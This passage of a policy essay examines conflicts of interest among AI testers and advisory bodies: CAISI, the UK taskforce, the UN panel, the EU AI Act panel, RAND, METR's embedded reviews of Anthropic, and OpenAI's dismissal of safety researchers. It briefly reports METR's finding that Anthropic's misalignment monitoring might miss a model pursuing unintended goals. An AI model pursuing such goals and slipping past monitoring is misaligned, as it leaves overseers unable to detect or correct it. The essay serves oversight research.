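Someone who has just left Anthropic might go easy on its models or still own shares in it. That would be an ordinary conflict of interest, and the department could have asked Burns to sell any shares and let a deputy handle Anthropic. But the administration was also in a dispute with Anthropic, which had refused the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology. Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, had declared the company a "supply chain risk to national security". If the White House removed Burns because of that dispute, his removal made the centre more dependent on politicians without reducing its dependence on industry. Burns had also worked for OpenAI, and neither account mentions any objection to that. This slightly favours the political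 explanation, although Anthropic was his more recent employer.

In April the Commerce Department announced Fall as "the next Director" and praised his scientific leadership, without mentioning a time limit. He resigned in July after three months in the post, and a Commerce official said the appointment had always been temporary, according to Axios' *Scoop*. Arvind Raman, who heads the centre's parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, became acting director.

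By then the centre had stopped publishing its evaluations. In June, officials including the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, told it to pause its public reports while the government carried out a new executive order on AI. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which relies on Wall Street Journal reporting, adds that some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. Under the order, the Treasury secretary and the heads of the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency develop a classified process for measuring what AI models can do in cyberattacks. The NSA's director decides when developers and researchers may see the results.

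Officials worried that people could misuse models such as Anthropic's Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons. That is a good reason to keep some details secret, but not to withhold every result. The success rate that the British institute published for Mythos Preview, for example, would not have helped an attacker. In a letter released by his office (2026), Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked the White House to let CAISI publish its research where possible. He pointed out that CAISI had warned the public about security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and argued that open findings help other researchers.

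In November the centre, now called CAISSI, still had no permanent director and was not publishing. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the government had asked CAISSI officials to report informally to a White House office. The centre gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

Some people think closeness to the White House could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. They have a point, since a small office without a leader is easy to ignore, and a private warning to the president's staff before a release may do more good than a public report months later. Critics fear that officials will alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Outsiders cannot tell whether this has happened while the centre publishes nothing. The government could keep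 the benefits of closeness and avoid this problem if the centre briefed the White House first and then published its findings on a fixed date.

The centre also depends on companies for its information. American car regulators crash-test cars and publish the results, and they can buy the cars without the manufacturer's permission. But an unreleased AI model is available only from its developer. The June order asks companies to provide models voluntarily up to 30 days before wider release, while an earlier draft reportedly said 90 days. OpenAI has asked the government to strengthen CAISI, so at least one big developer seems to want a capable federal tester. It may value the tester's advice, or hope that federal approval will reassure its customers.

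### Experts with ties on a British taskforce

Britain was more willing to hire people with ties. Its testing institute grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, which the government set up in 2023 under Ian Hogarth, a technology investor. Hogarth had to identify and address any personal or business interest that conflicted, or might appear to conflict, with his public role, so he was the first to judge whether he had a conflict. An investor would normally address one by selling shares or staying out of a decision.

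The journalism group The Citizens examined the outside ties of other people on the taskforce in *Inside the UK's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce*, published by Byline Times. Matt Clifford, vice chair of the advisory board, had co-founded an investment firm whose backers included two founders of DeepMind, now part of Google. Yoshua Bengio's research institute in Montreal had received $10 million from Google since 2016. The researcher David Krueger had received about $2.3 million from organisations linked to effective altruism, a movement that has funded much of the work on AI catastrophes. The responsible department said its normal conflict-of-interest policy applied to all appointments, but did not reply when The Citizens asked what this meant in practice.

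These ties could bias the taskforce in different directions. Google would presumably like light regulation, while donors worried about catastrophe might want strict rules. The article treats both as reasons for distrust, which is fair as a description of conflicts but gives little indication of which approach the taskforce would favor. The institute that followed published measurements of dozens of models, including some that companies might have preferred to keep private. That record makes it hard to argue that people with ties cannot run a useful testing body. It does not show that the ties had no effect, because outsiders don't know which tests the institute chose not to run.

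### The UN panel and its critics

The United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has forty members and is chaired by Bengio and the journalist and Nobel peace laureate Maria Ressa. Governments disagreed about how independent of them the panel should be. Oweke recalls in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that developing countries wanted governments to give the panel some guidance and have more say in nominating experts. Richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. There was wide agreement that the big technology companies should be kept at a distance, but four members work mainly for such companies.

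The panel's chairs and vice-chairs also have to write its procedures, including those on conflicts of interest, because governments could not agree on much more in the UN resolution that created it. In the equivalent bodies for climate and biodiversity, member states decide these procedures. The AI panel gains freedom from politicians, but its members set the rules for their own conflicts of interest.

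Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) argue in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* that the panel has not established its independence from companies or states. The panel named its donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund built on technology wealth) but did not disclose how much each gave or on what conditions. It also published no declarations of members' interests. Other scientific bodies vary in how much they disclose. The European Medicines Agency puts its experts' declarations in a searchable database, the World Health Organization discloses interests before meetings and reports, and the climate panel has a committee review confidential declarations. Tucker and colleagues want the AI panel to follow the most open of these.

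Another of their criticisms would apply even if no member had any ties. The panel warned that developers carry out many safety assessments of their own systems, but its own claims about what AI can do relied heavily on evidence from developers and groups close to them. Replacing the four company employees with professors would not change this, because the panel would still rely on test results that companies had chosen to publish.

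Tucker and colleagues also object that the panel presented a broad consensus and noted only that "no member endorses every point". Readers cannot tell who disagreed or about what. Recording disagreements would also help readers spot possible conflicts of interest. If the four company employees were less concerned about a risk than the other 36 members, readers could see that and ask why.

As for independence from states, the panel's secretariat sits in a UN office with its own policy mandate, although Oweke writes that member states had not wanted that office to host it. Tucker and colleagues would separate the secretariat from the office and pool donations so that no government funds a particular report.

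They say none of this is evidence of capture, and they disclose ties of their own. Virginia Dignum sat on the UN body that recommended creating the panel, and Tech Policy Press, which published the article, has received money from the Omidyar Network. Experts on AI governance with no ties at all may be hard to find.

### Strict rules and mixed membership

Article 68 of the European Union's AI Act requires members of its scientific panel to demonstrate "independence from any provider of AI systems or general-purpose AI models". The panel helps enforce the Act, advises on which models pose systemic risks and may examine companies' documents. A biased member could therefore do more direct harm than one on a panel that only writes reports.

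The article also says the Commission should actively manage conflicts of interest. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a campaign group, thinks this is impossible after years of company spending on universities and think tanks. ICCL's *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel* (2024) quotes David Michaels, a former head of the US workplace safety agency: "conflict of interest cannot be managed. It must be eliminated." The group cites a March 2024 court judgment in a pharmaceuticals case and predicts that AI companies will overturn decisions in court if the panel is not impartial. This is a practical argument for strictness, because a regulator could be right about a dangerous model and still lose the case if one of its advisers had worked for a rival.

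ICCL expected the Commission to find plenty of excellent academics without conflicts. That seems optimistic if companies hold as much of the expertise as Von Knebel claims. The rule is also very broad. "Any provider of AI systems" could include a start-up that sells scheduling software to dentists, and a professor who advises such a company would not obviously compromise the regulation of OpenAI. ICCL suggested that the Commission put conflicted experts on the Act's separate advisory forum if it ran short of independent ones.

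*AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) made similar use of separate bodies. A committee of 15 to 20 experts would write the main report. Nobody working for a company or government could join, nor could anyone earning substantial consulting fees from one. Four working groups of 15 to 20 people would study particular subjects, and each could include up to three experts with industry ties. Companies would also have an advisory council that met the committee at least three times a year. Morse and colleagues thought company staff would share more of what they know if they had a regular place to do it.

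The proposed rule would admit former employees, so it would not have excluded Burns. Treating a past job less severely than a present one is sensible, but a former employee may still own shares in the company, and the proposal's exclusions do not mention owning shares.

Morse and colleagues deliberately gave politicians more influence than the UN eventually did. A council of 40 member states would approve the report and could change its wording with a two-thirds majority (27 votes). A single government could add a dissenting footnote but not block the text. Governments that had taken part might be more willing to act on the report, but any 27 of them could rewrite a finding they disliked.

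### Telling reviewers about the authors' interests

Some organisations let experts with conflicts of interest write the advice and have others check it. RAND, the research organisation that helped to draft Biden's AI order, did this with *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a ranked list of ways to protect AI systems from theft and attack. Three of its twelve authors work for Irregular, a company that tests security for AI developers and governments, and two of them co-founded the company and own shares in it. Another author co-founded Watertight AI, which makes tools for monitoring AI agents.

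The disclosure statement lists the recommendations that could bring each company more business. More than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and other fields helped rank the priorities. Five of the ten ranked most important appear in the disclosure statement, including rules for auditing AI companies and a system of permissions for AI agents. The overlap may be innocent, since people who think auditing is important are more likely to start a company that does it. But Irregular's staff also helped design the interviews and workshop that produced the ranking.

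RAND gave the statement to its peer reviewers before they read the paper, and asked them whether the method could have favoured the conflicted authors and whether the evidence supported the recommendations. The reviewers had no financial interest in any organisation the recommendations could affect, and had to declare their own ties. This arrangement avoids some of the weaknesses found in the experiments on disclosure, because reviewers know the subject and do not have to turn down an adviser in person.

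Reviewers can catch a leading interview question or an unsupported claim. They are less likely to notice that the list is missing a good idea that nobody at the workshop had a reason to suggest. The method also requires a written document and some time, so it would not have helped the British Treasury with advice it heard in a meeting.

### Evaluators who need a company's permission

The non-profit testing group METR needs a developer's permission to examine anything the developer has not released. It has still criticised Anthropic. In May 2026, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the company's February report had not adequately supported its claim of a very low risk of catastrophe from AI models automating research. The claim relied mainly on a survey of 16 Anthropic staff. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public version.

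METR's next review dealt with misalignment, the danger that a model will pursue goals its developers did not intend. Anthropic had claimed that the risk of a catastrophe from misalignment was low as of July 2026. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed as a best guess, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to do such harm. They attributed little of the low risk to Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

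Anthropic could have vetoed this review or removed any part of it, but it removed nothing, and METR made only minor changes after hearing the company's comments. The reviewers had, however, read an internal version of Anthropic's report containing examples that the public version left out. Those examples led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anyone without access to the examples had to rely on METR's judgment of how much weaker it was.

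In mid-October Anthropic announced better terms. Six METR staff would work in its offices with access much like an employee's, and the company would have no veto over their conclusions (Boero, 2026, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*). Anthropic kept the right to require some redactions (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*).

METR was already conducting a larger study at Anthropic. From August to October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks there and held about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and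 October 2025. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

Much of the evidence for these conclusions is secret. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it was removing information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That reason is plausible, and people who worry about AI might also want to keep competitors from learning how to go faster. METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could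 and could not discuss.

METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. An honest summary is a fairly good substitute for clear evidence, but a summary of ambiguous evidence depends on the evaluator's judgement, and a second evaluator might have read the evidence differently. The evidence METR could publish shows how much such judgements can matter. Its main estimate from benchmark scores was that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.9, but other ways of doing the analysis gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4.

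In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR, argued in September that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can. Cotra says this would let companies learn from each other's safety work, let outside scientists join the debate about standards, and let everyone see which evaluators were good. Without that evidence, a company could pick a friendly evaluator and few people would notice. Cotra accepts limits on disclosure. When METR investigated the Hugging Face break-in, it described its methods but did not share its prompts or code.

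The blogger SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR cannot be one, because it lacks independence, staff and any authority that Anthropic could not take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. In accounting, an auditor who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to step aside.

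METR's criticisms of Anthropic are good evidence that friendship has not silenced it, though a more distant group might have been harsher. The objection about authority is harder to answer. Dario Amodei compared embedded evaluators to government supervisors inside banks, but a bank, unlike an AI company, cannot dismiss them. Even supervisors with legal powers can come to identify with the bank, as the regulator's employee in Kwak's story did.

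Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. METR meets the financial part of this standard, but it is hard to say that it meets the operational part when it needs Anthropic's permission, and in this case Anthropic's computers, to do the work. Accenture, another of Anthropic's evaluators, has a generative AI business, which gives it an interest in customers trusting AI even if it owns no Anthropic shares.

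### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on company staff who are willing to talk to them. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation found they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information. The researchers disputed this and accused OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety, the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

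Korbak said the company had told him the problem was how he communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared that OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

Both accounts could be partly true. A company is entitled to keep some secrets even from an evaluator it invited, and the researchers may have shared something they should not have. But employees who saw the dismissals may now tell METR less, even if the dismissals were fair. Before an evaluation starts, the company and the evaluator could agree in writing on what staff may discuss, and the evaluator could publish that agreement. Staff would then know what they could say, and outsiders could more easily judge whether a later dismissal was fair.

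### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | What it fixes | What it costs or leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Others can see the tie | Most people cannot tell how far to discount the advice |
| Recusal | Nobody decides about their own company | The body loses their knowledge where it is greatest |
| Divestment | A favourable decision no longer pays | Friendships and loyalties remain, and good candidates may refuse the job |
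| Mixed membership | The body learns what companies know | Company members may share a bias |
| Public funding | Experts need no company or donor money | Politicians control the budget |
| Publication | Outsiders can check the work | It can reveal trade secrets or methods of attack |

Disclosure takes little effort and makes the other remedies possible, since a body cannot recuse an adviser over a conflict it doesn't know about. It is most effective when it goes to people with the skill and time to act on it, like RAND's reviewers. The UN panel could publish its members' declarations with almost no effort, and has no good reason not to.

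Recusal works better for a tester on a large team than for a director. If Burns had stayed out of evaluations of Anthropic's models, he could still have judged OpenAI's, and a harsh verdict might have helped Anthropic win customers. If he had also stayed out of evaluations of competitors' models, he would have had little left to direct. PCAST, the president's science council, has the same problem with members whose companies compete with the firms they may advise on.

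Divestment keeps the expert's knowledge and removes the most obvious temptation, so it is probably the best single rule for someone joining from a company. But it can be very expensive for the expert. Suppose a researcher owns shares that would sell for $2 million today and that she could reasonably expect to be worth $6 million after the company goes public. By selling now, she would give up an expected $4 million, or 20 years' pay at a government salary of $200,000. Some of the best candidates would turn the job down, and governments would have to decide whether the rule was worth losing them.

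How much company members bias a panel's conclusions depends on how the panel reaches them. If four of forty members lean 10 points in the industry's favour and the panel averages everyone's estimates, the result moves by only 1 point. If the other 36 know so little about the newest models that they defer to the four, the result could move by nearly 10. Company experts are therefore more useful as witnesses, or in a working group, than as authors of the conclusions. The other members need to know enough to question them, and former employees without shares could supply that knowledge.

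Matching the British institute's budget would cost CAISSI about $70 million more a year, a small sum beside the revenue of the companies it tests. The money would pay for staff and computing power, but it would not have saved Burns's job or kept the centre publishing reports, because higher officials made both decisions. Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman, wants to make the centre permanent by law. The law would protect the centre better if it also gave the director a fixed term and set a deadline for publishing each evaluation.

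Publication reduces the need for trust more than any other remedy, because readers can check an argument without knowing anything about the author's shares or friends. Companies and security officials also have the most reason to resist it, and they are sometimes right. At a minimum, an evaluator should be free to report what was removed, who removed it and whether the conclusion depends on it, as METR did in November. A second team with security clearance, perhaps from the British institute, could read the redacted evidence and publish whether it agreed with the conclusion. This would help most when the evidence is as ambiguous as Anthropic's. The second team would need Anthropic's consent too, unless legislators gave evaluators a right of access like the one bank supervisors have.
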